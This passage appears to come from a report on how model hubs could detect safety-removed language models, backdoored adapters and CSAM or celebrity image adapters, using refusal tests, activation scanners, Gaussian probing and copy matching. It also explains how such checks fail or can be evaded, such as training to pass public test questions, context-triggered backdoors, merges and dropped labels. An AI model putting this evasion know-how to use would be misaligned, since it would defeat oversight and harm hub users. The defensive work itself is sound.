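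Running a model can also show that its label is wrong. Hurtado ran 71 models described as altered, and 14 still refused harmful requests. An automatic judge classified the models, and a second judge from another developer agreed with it on 55 of the 59 models that both assessed. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter less for classifying a whole model than for classifying single answers, where Sokhansanj found large disagreements.

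Messenger's test took two to three minutes per model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and would take longer on larger models. For adapters, a hub could keep the base model loaded, swap adapters and reuse the base model's result.

If the test questions are public, an uploader can train a model to refuse them and still answer other harmful questions. A hub would do better to write its own questions, keep them private and change them regularly. Even then, the test would probably miss a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that pass standard safety evaluations and become harmful only in a certain context, such as when their instructions mention a particular year.

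### Removed refusals in a model's activations

Few researchers have tried to use a model's activations to detect whether its refusals have been removed. Messenger and Hurtado both did so with full models, so their results may not apply to adapters.

Messenger's scanner uses pairs of similar questions, one harmful and one harmless. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The scanner records the model's internal state at the end of each question and finds the direction that leads from the average harmless state to the average harmful one. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction:

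separation = (μ₁ − μ₀) / s

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless questions, and s is the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 10 and 2, with a spread of 2, the separation is 4. Messenger treats a separation above 3.5 as a sign of intact safety training and one below 2 as a sign that it is missing. The scan uses 16 pairs for each of three kinds of harmful request and takes 10 to 40 seconds.

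| Model | Harmful requests answered | Separation | Scanner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, unaltered | 5% | 4.66 | Intact |
| Gemma 2, abliterated | 100% | 4.54 | Intact |
| Llama 3.1, unaltered | 57% | 5.67 | Intact |
| Llama 3.1, abliterated | 93% | 3.33 | Weakened |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned to comply | 97% | 5.45 | Intact |
| Mistral 7B, unaltered | 95% | 1.39 | Missing |

Messenger reports 71% accuracy (10 of 14 verdicts correct) when each model is judged by thresholds calculated without it. Two of the four errors are arguably correct verdicts, because the scanner rated the Mistral model and the abliterated Llama model as worse than their labels implied, and both answered nearly every harmful request. The other two errors are serious: the scanner passed altered models that complied with almost every harmful request. In the fine-tuned Llama model, harmful and harmless questions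 stayed well separated in every layer that Messenger checked. The model apparently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer refuses the harmful ones.

The separation also depends heavily on the choice of questions. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the plausible range for a typical score was 3.4 units wide, and 62% of the ranges included the pass mark of 3.5. Compression had much less effect. Storing Llama 3.1 at 4 bits per weight changed its scores by at most 4.4%, so the scanner should work about as well on compressed copies.

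A second mode compares the direction in the upload with that in a trusted copy of the original. Messenger reports that this catches the abliterated Gemma model, but the published figures don't clearly support that. A model passes if the similarity is above 0.8 and the separation changes by less than 20%. In the layer where the scanner normally reads Gemma, the similarity was 0.83 and the change about 15%, so the model would pass.

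Hurtado's activation measure takes the refusal direction from a trusted base model and divides the upload's separation along that direction by the base model's own. A ratio near 1 means the refusal mechanism is still there, and a ratio near 0 means someone has removed it. The ratio alone reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.90 for Hurtado's weight measure on the same models.

Hurtado then set the threshold without using the family of models under test. The activation ratio caught 83% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones. Adding the weight measure raised detection to 90% and cut false alarms to 11%. On the same models, Messenger's scanner caught 35% in its basic mode and 42% in its comparison mode. Activation-based tools miss some altered models partly because whether a reasoning model refuses may depend on the reasoning it generates after the tools have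 read its internal state.

For language models of this size, such a detector is only a minute or two faster than the plain refusal test, which Hurtado used to decide which models counted as altered.

### Hidden triggers in language-model adapters

A moderator who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try many phrases and watch for unusual changes in the answers. Lelle tested this on 34 adapters for a small Qwen model, 30 of which had backdoors. The detector put each of 21 phrases in front of the test inputs and recorded how often the answer changed in the attacker's favour.

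The detector separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, even if none matched it exactly. When no phrase resembled the trigger, the AUROC fell to about 0.92, and the detector caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on which of two statistics it used. The backdoors it missed worked only some of the time. With a different trigger that resembled none of the phrases, one of the two statistics failed completely.

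Lelle's weight scan caught the backdoored adapters that the behavioural detector missed, but only the behavioural detector transferred to a larger Qwen model. The main test included only four clean adapters, and neither detector flagged any of them.

Other tools search for the trigger instead of guessing it. A scanner from Microsoft tries to make a model repeat poisoned training examples it memorised, then looks for phrases that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models, though that is again a small sample. It was less reliable when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

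*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can find phrases related to a backdoor's trigger without activating the backdoor. On a model that misbehaved when its prompt began with a code word about deployment, the method's top results were phrases about being deployed. None of them produced the bad behaviour, so a moderator who only tried those phrases would have seen nothing wrong. They would still help the moderator choose a subject for further test phrases.

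### Checking an image adapter for a known person

To check an image adapter, a moderator could look for a prompt that produces the suspected subject and then examine the pictures. This is slow and often fails, because uploaders don't always disclose the words that make the adapter produce it. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, tested several such methods on adapters of 50 celebrities. The best method was right 75% of the time and took about 19 minutes per check.

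Their alternative needs about ten pictures of the person but generates none. It adds noise to those pictures, then measures how well the base model and the adapted model can each estimate the noise. If the adapter has learned to depict the person, the adapted model should do better, relative to the base model, on these pictures than on pictures of other people. The method was right 92% of the time on the celebrity adapters and took about 54 seconds per check. Its accuracy was also above 90% on 690 models from Civitai, which depicted celebrities and characters from cartoons, games and films.

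This could help someone who suspects that an unlabelled adapter depicts them, since they could give the hub ten photographs to check it against. Each check covers one subject and one adapter, so a hub could not search its whole collection for everyone this way. It also could not use the method for CSAM, because that would require sample images of abuse.

### How Gaussian probing works

Attempting to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose and even if the attempt fails. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) therefore introduces Gaussian probing, a method that needs no prompt, sample images or finished picture. It is named after the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution from which it draws random numbers. The research team includes members of Thorn, a US non-profit that builds child-safety technology.

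1. The auditor loads the adapter into its base model and feeds in random noise.
2. The model removes noise in 30 steps. At each step, the program records the activations in chosen layers, but it never turns the result into an image.
3. The auditor repeats this with many different noise inputs, called probes.
4. The program averages the recordings over all steps and probes, which leaves one list of numbers per adapter.
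5. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose content is already known, assigns the list to a category.

With m probes and T steps, the average is:

Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hⱼₜ

Hⱼₜ is the set of activations for probe j at step t. Suppose one activation is 2.0 and 2.4 at two steps for the first probe, and 1.8 and 2.2 for the second, so its average is 2.1. If that activation averages about 2.1 for most landscape adapters and 2.6 for most pornographic ones, it helps the classifier tell them apart.

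Suriyakumar and colleagues expect this to work because a small change in the weights shifts the activations roughly in proportion. Changes that don't alter how the model processes noise hardly affect the average, whereas a detector that reads the raw weights treats all weight changes as equally important.

### The controlled study with pornographic and ordinary images

The researchers first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They randomly varied the rank, learning rate, training length and number of images so a classifier could not rely on these settings. They tested three image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, with 1,024 probes per adapter. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the raw weights, compressed to 256 numbers per layer.

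Both classifiers were almost perfect when the researchers split the adapters at random into training and test groups. The task was fairly easy because the pornographic adapters were trained on only three datasets, so adapters trained on the same or similar pictures probably ended up in both groups.

A harder version of the test left one ordinary dataset and one pornographic dataset out of the training. Both classifiers still did well. The classifier using raw weights did better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, while the one using Gaussian probing did better for SDXL.

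Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the better results from raw weights to traces of the training datasets. Each image collection has its own quirks, such as a common drawing style, which can show up in an adapter's weights. The researchers tested whether both classifiers could tell apart adapters trained on two datasets of the same kind, such as two collections of ordinary photographs. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing did little better than guessing, while the classifier using raw weights separated the datasets well. Probing therefore seems to respond mainly to whether the content is pornographic, though for SDXL it also appeared to use information about the dataset.

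This shows that the raw weights contain information about the dataset, but not that this information explains their lead. A classifier can't recognise a dataset it has never seen, though it could still benefit if the pornographic collections share some irrelevant feature that the ordinary ones lack. Alternatively, the raw weights might hold more information about the content.

The study also probes the text encoder, which the UK AI Security Institute's weight-based detector doesn't read. Some of the adapters changed only the text encoder, so that detector can't detect them. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the text-encoder probes raised the share of pornographic adapters the classifier caught by 28 percentage points and its AUROC by 0.067.

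### Adapters from Civitai

Suriyakumar and colleagues next collected about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai and used descriptions, sample pictures and user reports to sort them into ordinary and adult content. Gaussian probing distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.920 using the raw weights.

The raw weights' score depended on a shortcut, the size of the adapters' updates. Makers of adult adapters tended to use a higher rank and learning rate, which made their updates larger. A classifier that saw only each layer's update size did about as well as the one that saw the compressed weights. When the researchers removed these size differences from the test adapters, the raw weights' AUROC fell to 0.832 and their false positive rate rose by 20%. Gaussian probing scored 0.943.

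This weakness doesn't affect the weight-based detector from Africa and colleagues, which ignores the size of the updates.

### The test on CSAM adapters

The most important test used adapters that people had made to produce CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Authorised organisations kept these adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed them. The classifier had to distinguish them from ordinary and adult adapters collected from Civitai.

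Gaussian probing identified all 126 CSAM adapters. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, it wrongly classed fewer than 1% of the ordinary adapters as CSAM. For FLUX.1-dev, it wrongly classed 4.21% of the ordinary adapters and 1.90% of the adult ones as CSAM. Classifying the adapters from their raw weights worked much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 for separating CSAM adapters from the others, probably because the classifier had few examples and very many weights per adapter.

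Precision, the share of flagged adapters that belong to the category, depends on how many harmless adapters the test includes. If the test had included 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adult adapters for FLUX.1-dev, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 61 of them and correctly flagged 74 harmful ones, for a precision of 55%. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on CSAM, in which case the precision would be higher, but only an authorised body could check this.

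The perfect detection rate is less certain for the older models. A detector that misses one CSAM adapter in ten would still have a 15% chance of catching all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, though almost no chance of catching all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. A larger doubt is that the CSAM adapters came from a different source than the rest, and a few people may have made many of them. The classifier could have learned partly to recognise those makers' habits, and it might miss adapters made by others. Outsiders can't check this because the researchers withheld details of the collection for security reasons. The researchers describe the results as evidence that the categories can be separated under these conditions, and do not claim near-perfect detection on a working hub.

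Despite those doubts, this is the strongest evidence that software can recognise CSAM adapters, because the other detectors have been tested only on harmless substitutes.

### Activations and weights on the same adapters

Africa and colleagues compared Gaussian probing with their own weight-based detector on harmless adapters. The main comparison covered 860 of the 957 adapters in their seven-subject test. Balanced accuracy in the table is the share of each subject's adapters that a detector assigned to the right subject, averaged over the subjects.

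| Test | Weights | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven subjects, AUROC | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.993 to 0.995 |
| Seven subjects, balanced accuracy | 74% | 82% | 88% to 90% |
| Apparent age, AUROC | 0.993 | 0.967 | Not given |
| Animal genus, AUROC | 0.987 | 0.860 | Not given |

The activation-based detector did better on birds, scenes and textures, while the weight-based detector did better on age, animal genus, objects and land cover. The two make partly different mistakes, which is why combining them beats using either alone. One successful combination accepted the answer of whichever detector was more confident, which was the weight-based one for 52% of the adapters.

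The comparison may understate how well activations work for detection. Africa and colleagues recorded them in one part of the model, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results by combining several layers. The weights' advantage on age matters for CSAM, but only Gaussian probing has been tried on real CSAM adapters. Testing both methods on the adapters that the authorised organisations hold would show whether combining them also helps on those adapters.

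Gaussian probing also needs a graphics processor, while the weight-based detector runs on an ordinary processor. Africa and colleagues used 1,024 probes with 30 steps each, so the model had to perform 30,720 denoising steps for every adapter. Far fewer steps may be enough. In the CSAM test on FLUX.1-dev, Suriyakumar and colleagues identified all 74 adapters with only four probes, or 120 steps, although that test also had the most false alarms among ordinary adapters.

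## Screening a whole hub: error rates, merged models and copies

A detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms on a hub, because nearly all the uploads it checks are harmless. Hubs also host merged models, compressed copies and adapters that people combine after downloading, and researchers have barely tested weight-space detectors on these. For now, a hub could find many safety-removed language models with less computation by searching the text on their pages and looking for copies of known files.

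### How many flags would be right

The share of flags that are right depends on the share of uploads that are harmful (p), the share of harmful uploads that the detector catches (c) and the false positive rate (f):

share of flags that are right = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

10a Labs counted 12,182 safety-removed models on Hugging Face, not including datasets. Suppose a hub of 2 million models, about Hugging Face's size in 2025, contains that many. A detector that catches 95% of them would correctly flag about 11,600. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 19,900 harmless models, so only 37% of its flags would be right. At 0.1%, it would flag about 2,000 harmless models, and 85% of its flags would be right.

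By late October 2026, Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models. If the number of safety-removed models had stayed the same, the shares would fall to 27% and 78%. The true shares would be somewhat higher, because people have uploaded more safety-removed models since 10a Labs' data ended in March.

These error rates are assumptions, and researchers have measured much worse rates on publicly shared safety-removed models. Hurtado's best combination of weight and activation measures detected 90% of the altered models but wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Across 3.19 million models, that would produce about 350,000 false alarms, and only 3% of the flagged models would be altered ones.

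If moderators checked only new uploads, a larger share of flags would be correct. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *估值874亿！传Hugging Face要卖身* (2026), the hub received about 747,000 new models in the first 7.7 months of 2026, or 97,000 a month. 10a Labs found that safety-removed uploads peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month early that year, about 1% of new models, compared with 0.4% of the whole hub. If a detector caught 95% of safety-removed models and had a 1% false positive rate, about half its flags would be correct, and moderators would face about 32 false alarms a day.

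Safety-removed models also seem to be more common among popular uploads. Of the top 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list one day in late October, four (13%), including one image generator, had names indicating that their safeguards had been removed. If 13% of the models a hub checked were safety-removed, about 70% of its flags would be correct even with a 6% false positive rate. Thirty models on one day are too few for a reliable estimate, but a hub that checked its most popular uploads first would probably get fewer false alarms for each correct flag.

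### What a test without errors can establish

If a detector's true false positive rate is f, the chance of flagging none of n harmless adapters is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the rate at which this chance falls to 5% as the upper limit, with 95% confidence:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their backdoor detectors on 50 harmless adapters and found no false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 6%. Pooling the results for the three model families gives 150 adapters and lowers that upper limit to 2%. But each family has its own detector, which may have its own error rate, and all the harmless test adapters were trained on text from the same four datasets.

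Africa and colleagues ran their age detector on 627 unrelated adapters and found no confident errors, which puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on the rate of such errors. They later extended the test to 657 adapters and again found none, which barely changes the limit.

The table applies these limits to a detector that catches 95% of 12,182 safety-removed models.

| False positive rate | Basis | Flags that are right, 2 million models | Flags that are right, 3.19 million models | False alarms, 3.19 million models |
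|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Assumption | 85% | 78% | 3,200 |
| 0.5% | No errors on 627 adapters | 54% | 42% | 15,900 |
| 1% | Assumption | 37% | 27% | 31,800 |
| 6% | No errors on 50 adapters | 9% | 6% | 191,000 |

Neither test concerned removed refusals, so the table shows only what rates of that size would mean for a hub.

The limits also hold only if the test adapters resemble the hub's uploads, and in both studies the researchers trained the adapters themselves. A hub could get better evidence by running a detector on several thousand randomly chosen uploads and checking the flagged ones by hand. To support a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 harmless uploads with no false alarms.

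### Merged and compressed models

If a hub knows the base of a model with one adapter merged into it, it can subtract the base weights and screen the adapter's update. A blend of two models is harder. If both come from the same base and changed it by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the difference is:

W − W₀ = λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂

Suppose the first change has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), with a leading direction of (0.6, 0.8). The second has rows (0, 5) and (0, 0), with a leading direction of (1, 0), and both have a singular value of 5. Their sum has rows (3, 5) and (4, 0), and its leading direction is about (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the other two. Averaging the changes instead of adding them halves the numbers but leaves this direction the same. A detector that uses only the leading direction could therefore miss both parents' changes.

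Using several directions would preserve more information. On adapters with one subject each, Africa and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.985 by using three directions instead of one. The gain might be larger for merged models, but they did not test any. Their closest experiment mixed face pictures into the training data of unrelated adapters. The detector distinguished these from adapters trained without faces with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 when faces made up 5% to 10% of the pictures, and perfectly when they made up half. This is only weak evidence about merged models, because training one adapter on mixed pictures is not the same as adding two finished adapters.

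When a model's base is unknown, the number and shape of its weight matrices narrow the candidates. A hub could subtract each candidate's weights from the model's and choose the candidate that leaves the smallest difference. This will probably work for a lightly altered model from a well-known family, but not if the base was never published. A merged model can also have parents built on different versions of a model, so that no single base matches all its weights.

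The base that an uploader names may also be wrong. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon examined public adapters for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Some had been made for a different version of the model, though their uploaders hadn't said so, and others hardly changed the model. Including these faulty adapters increased merging's apparent interference with the model's abilities by about 10 percentage points. They propose checking the base and the size of the update before merging. A hub also needs to check the base, because subtracting the wrong one would leave differences between two official releases that the uploader did not make.

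Compression adds rounding errors, which can be larger than the change a detector is meant to find. Suppose a matrix's weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08. Storing each weight in four bits allows 16 values about 0.011 apart, so a typical rounding error is about 0.003. An edit that changes a typical weight by 0.001 is about a third as large as that error.

The edit may still be visible if it forms a single pattern, because rounding errors spread across thousands of patterns. In an n by n matrix of random errors with typical size s, the largest singular value is about 2s√n, which is 0.4 here. The edit's singular value is 0.001 × 4,096, or about 4.1, which is ten times as large. These sizes are only an illustration, and real rounding errors are not completely random.

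No published test establishes how well weight-space screening works on compressed merged models. The 4-bit test by Africa and colleagues covered only separate adapters, and Hurtado's harmless models included no compressed copies. A hub will often find it easier to locate the uncompressed model that a copy came from and screen that instead.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

A portrait adapter and an adapter for lawful pornography can each pass review, but a user can combine them to make non-consensual intimate images. A hub can't test every combination in advance. The 63,288 image adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed form about 2 billion pairs. At one second per pair, checking them would take 63 years of processor time, not counting combinations of three or more adapters or different adapter strengths.

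*LoRATK* tests a related danger in language models by training an adapter with a backdoor once, then merging it with several useful adapters without further training. The combinations kept both the backdoor and the useful abilities, so people have a good reason to download such a merge and may not notice its harmful part. But one of the adapters was harmful from the start, so this experiment doesn't test whether two harmless adapters can become harmful together.

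Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research showing that removing CSAM from an image model's training data does not fully prevent the model from producing it, because the model can combine concepts learned from lawful pictures. Two adapters could plausibly supply those concepts separately, but the research concerned concepts within one model.

The two main studies on screening image adapters for CSAM did not test combinations. Suriyakumar and colleagues looked only for adapters trained directly on harmful material and explicitly excluded harm that arises from combining adapters or merging models. Africa and colleagues list stacked adapters among the cases they left out.

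When a hub runs its own generator, it knows which adapters a user has combined. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that Civitai modifies the models in its online generator to suppress CSAM, but depends on reports from users and outside organisations to find harmful uploads.

### Finding copies

The easiest way to find a copy is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from every bit of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do if the hub uses a standard method such as SHA-256. A hub can store the hashes of files it has removed and block exact copies when someone uploads them. This would work for the two Hugging Face repositories in the *Monet* study that held the same 9,982 files.

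Changing even one bit produces a different hash, so this method misses a copy that somebody has compressed, merged or converted to another format. None of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted would match the original's hash, although a hub could recognise a compressed file that someone reposts unchanged. Hashing each weight matrix separately would also catch copies in which only the file's description has changed.

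To recognise altered copies, a hub could compare the weights themselves. Suppose it already has a safety-removed model and knows how that model differs from its base, Δ. For a suspected copy C, it could calculate:

score = ⟨C − W₀, Δ⟩ / ⟨Δ, Δ⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If Δ is (3, 4) and the suspected copy differs from the base by (2.9, 4.2), the score is (8.7 + 16.8)/25, or 1.02. A score near 1 suggests that the upload contains the whole change, and a score near 0 suggests that it contains none. For a blend, the score should be close to the safety-removed parent's share of the blend, if the other parent's changes are unrelated to Δ.

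In the compression example, random rounding errors would typically shift this score by less than 0.001. Recognising a known change is therefore much easier than finding an unknown one. But harmless models may share part of the same change, and none of these studies measured how often the comparison would go wrong on a real hub. Disguising a copy may also defeat the comparison.

After removing a model, moderators could also find its declared descendants through the lineage tags that Laufer and colleagues studied. Uploaders can leave the tags out or name the wrong parent, so researchers have also tried to infer family trees from the weights. Laufer and colleagues cite one such study, which found that models nearer the root tend to have larger weights. This may help put known relatives in order, but it doesn't show that a model has lost its refusals.

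Casper and colleagues list provenance, or tracing where a model came from, among the open technical problems for models with public weights. Better tracing would help a hub remove the copies it hosts, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

### What a ban would do to labels

Most known safety-removed models are labelled as such, but researchers found them largely by those labels, so the share of all safety-removed models that carry a label is unknown.

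A hub could repeat the 10a Labs search today. If GPT-5 judged the candidates correctly, the 70% it accepted is the share the search alone got right. If a weight detector caught 95% of safety-removed models and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, only 27% of the models it flagged across the whole hub would be safety-removed. The search also needs no access to the weights and works the same way for full models, adapters and compressed copies.

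A ban on safety-removed models would give uploaders a reason to drop these labels. If half of the 12,182 models lost theirs, a text search would miss 6,091 models, about 0.2% of the hub. The hub would then need weight-space screening more, but the flags from that screening would be less reliable. With the same weight detector, only 15% of the flags on unlabelled models would be right, or 65% if the false positive rate were 0.1%.

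Uploaders who hid what their models do would also make them harder for users to find, because users search for the same words as moderators. Some uploaders would share links elsewhere or invent new terms, which moderators could learn too. Others might stop uploading. A ban could therefore reduce how many people use these models, even if it made the remaining ones harder to detect.

Uploaders might be more willing to label their models if the hub treated honest uploaders better. The hub could let a labelled model with weak abilities stay behind an access gate, but remove an unlabelled one as soon as moderators found it. This would work only if the hub caught enough unlabelled models for uploaders to take the risk of removal seriously. None of the takedown cases tested such a rule.

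### A layered process

A hub could first run checks that need little compute and reserve the more demanding ones for doubtful uploads. Africa and colleagues propose weight-space screening as one layer alongside a review of descriptions and perceptual hashing, which matches pictures to known illegal ones even if they have been slightly altered. Hashing could catch a known image on an adapter's page, but not a newly generated one. The UK AI Security Institute describes a UK protocol on AI-generated CSAM that similarly suggests monitoring, access controls and response processes for sites that host models.

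The table combines steps that researchers have mostly studied separately. No study here tested the whole sequence on a hub, so the order of the steps and how they fit together are inferences.

| Step | Cost per upload | Likely errors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Almost nothing | Misses unlabelled models; about 30% of candidates are false hits | 10a Labs tested it, without a human check |
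| Copy matching | Little for hashes, more for comparing weights | Hashes miss altered copies | Hashing is standard; comparing weights is an inference |
| Weight-space screening | Low for adapters, higher for full models | Unfamiliar training methods, wrong base, blends | Controlled tests and a small number of public models |
| Test run | Two to three minutes on a graphics processor for a small language model | Misses backdoors; may blame an uploader for a base model that rarely refused | Tests on small language models |
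| Human review | Perhaps 15 minutes of staff time | Inconsistent decisions, especially under vague rules | Inference |
| Appeal | More staff time | Corrects false alarms but not missed models | Inference |

Suppose people upload 97,000 models in a month, of which 1,000 are safety-removed and 900 of those have revealing labels. If a text search found all 900 and 70% of its results were correct, as in 10a Labs' search, it would return about 1,290 candidates. A weight detector that catches 95% of safety-removed models and wrongly flags 1% of other models could then check the rest of the uploads. It would find 95 of the 100 unlabelled safety-removed models and raise about 960 false alarms.

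Running a refusal test on all 2,340 flagged uploads would take roughly 100 hours on a graphics processor. This would cost about $200 at $2 an hour, the approximate price implied by Anthropic's cost of altering GLM-5.3. If the test caught 95% of the safety-removed models and misidentified 5% of the others, reviewers would receive about 1,010 cases, of which 93% would be correctly identified. At 15 minutes per case, reviewing them would take one or two people a month.

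The calculation assumes that the refusal test and the weight detector make unrelated errors. Both could flag a harmless model that lost some refusals by accident, so reviewers would probably see more false alarms than calculated. The example also treats every upload as a small language model.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that running every adapter is too slow for a hub. Their argument is strong for detecting backdoors with unknown triggers, but much weaker for detecting removed refusals. At two and a half minutes each, testing a month's 97,000 uploads would take about 4,000 processor hours and cost around $8,000. Testing models with hundreds of billions of weights would cost far more, but a hub could reserve those tests for uploads that people download often.

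*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, well above an earlier estimate of about half, and that 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. A hub could avoid most of the tests by running only models that have reached 200 downloads. It would still need to check less popular models in ways that take less computing, since one download may be enough for a serious crime.

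For image adapters, activation probing would have to replace the refusal test. Using this method, Suriyakumar and colleagues wrongly classed 4.21% of ordinary FLUX.1-dev adapters as CSAM adapters. At that rate, screening as many Flux adapters as Africa and colleagues surveyed would produce about 1,800 false alarms. A moderator could not resolve these cases by looking at sample output, so the hub would have to narrow them down by other means and refer the rest to an authorised organisation.

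Human reviewers also have to interpret the rules. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that automated filtering could turn into censorship without clear policies and human oversight. They also found that uploaders often label adapters trained on sexual material as ordinary. A reviewer may therefore decide to add a warning label to such an adapter rather than remove it, a choice that can't be made from a detector's score alone.

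An appeal can correct some errors quickly. If a weight detector flags a model because its maker strengthened its refusals, a refusal test will clear it. The number of successful appeals would also help a hub estimate its false positive rate, but the estimate would be too low because some makers of wrongly flagged models would give up or move to another site.

A hub can't use appeals to count the harmful models it misses, because nobody appeals a miss. To estimate the number, it would have to run refusal tests on a random sample of language models that had passed every check. Testing 3,000 models would take about 125 processor hours if they were small. If none were safety-removed, the true share could still be 0.1%, or about 3,200 models on a hub with 3.19 million.
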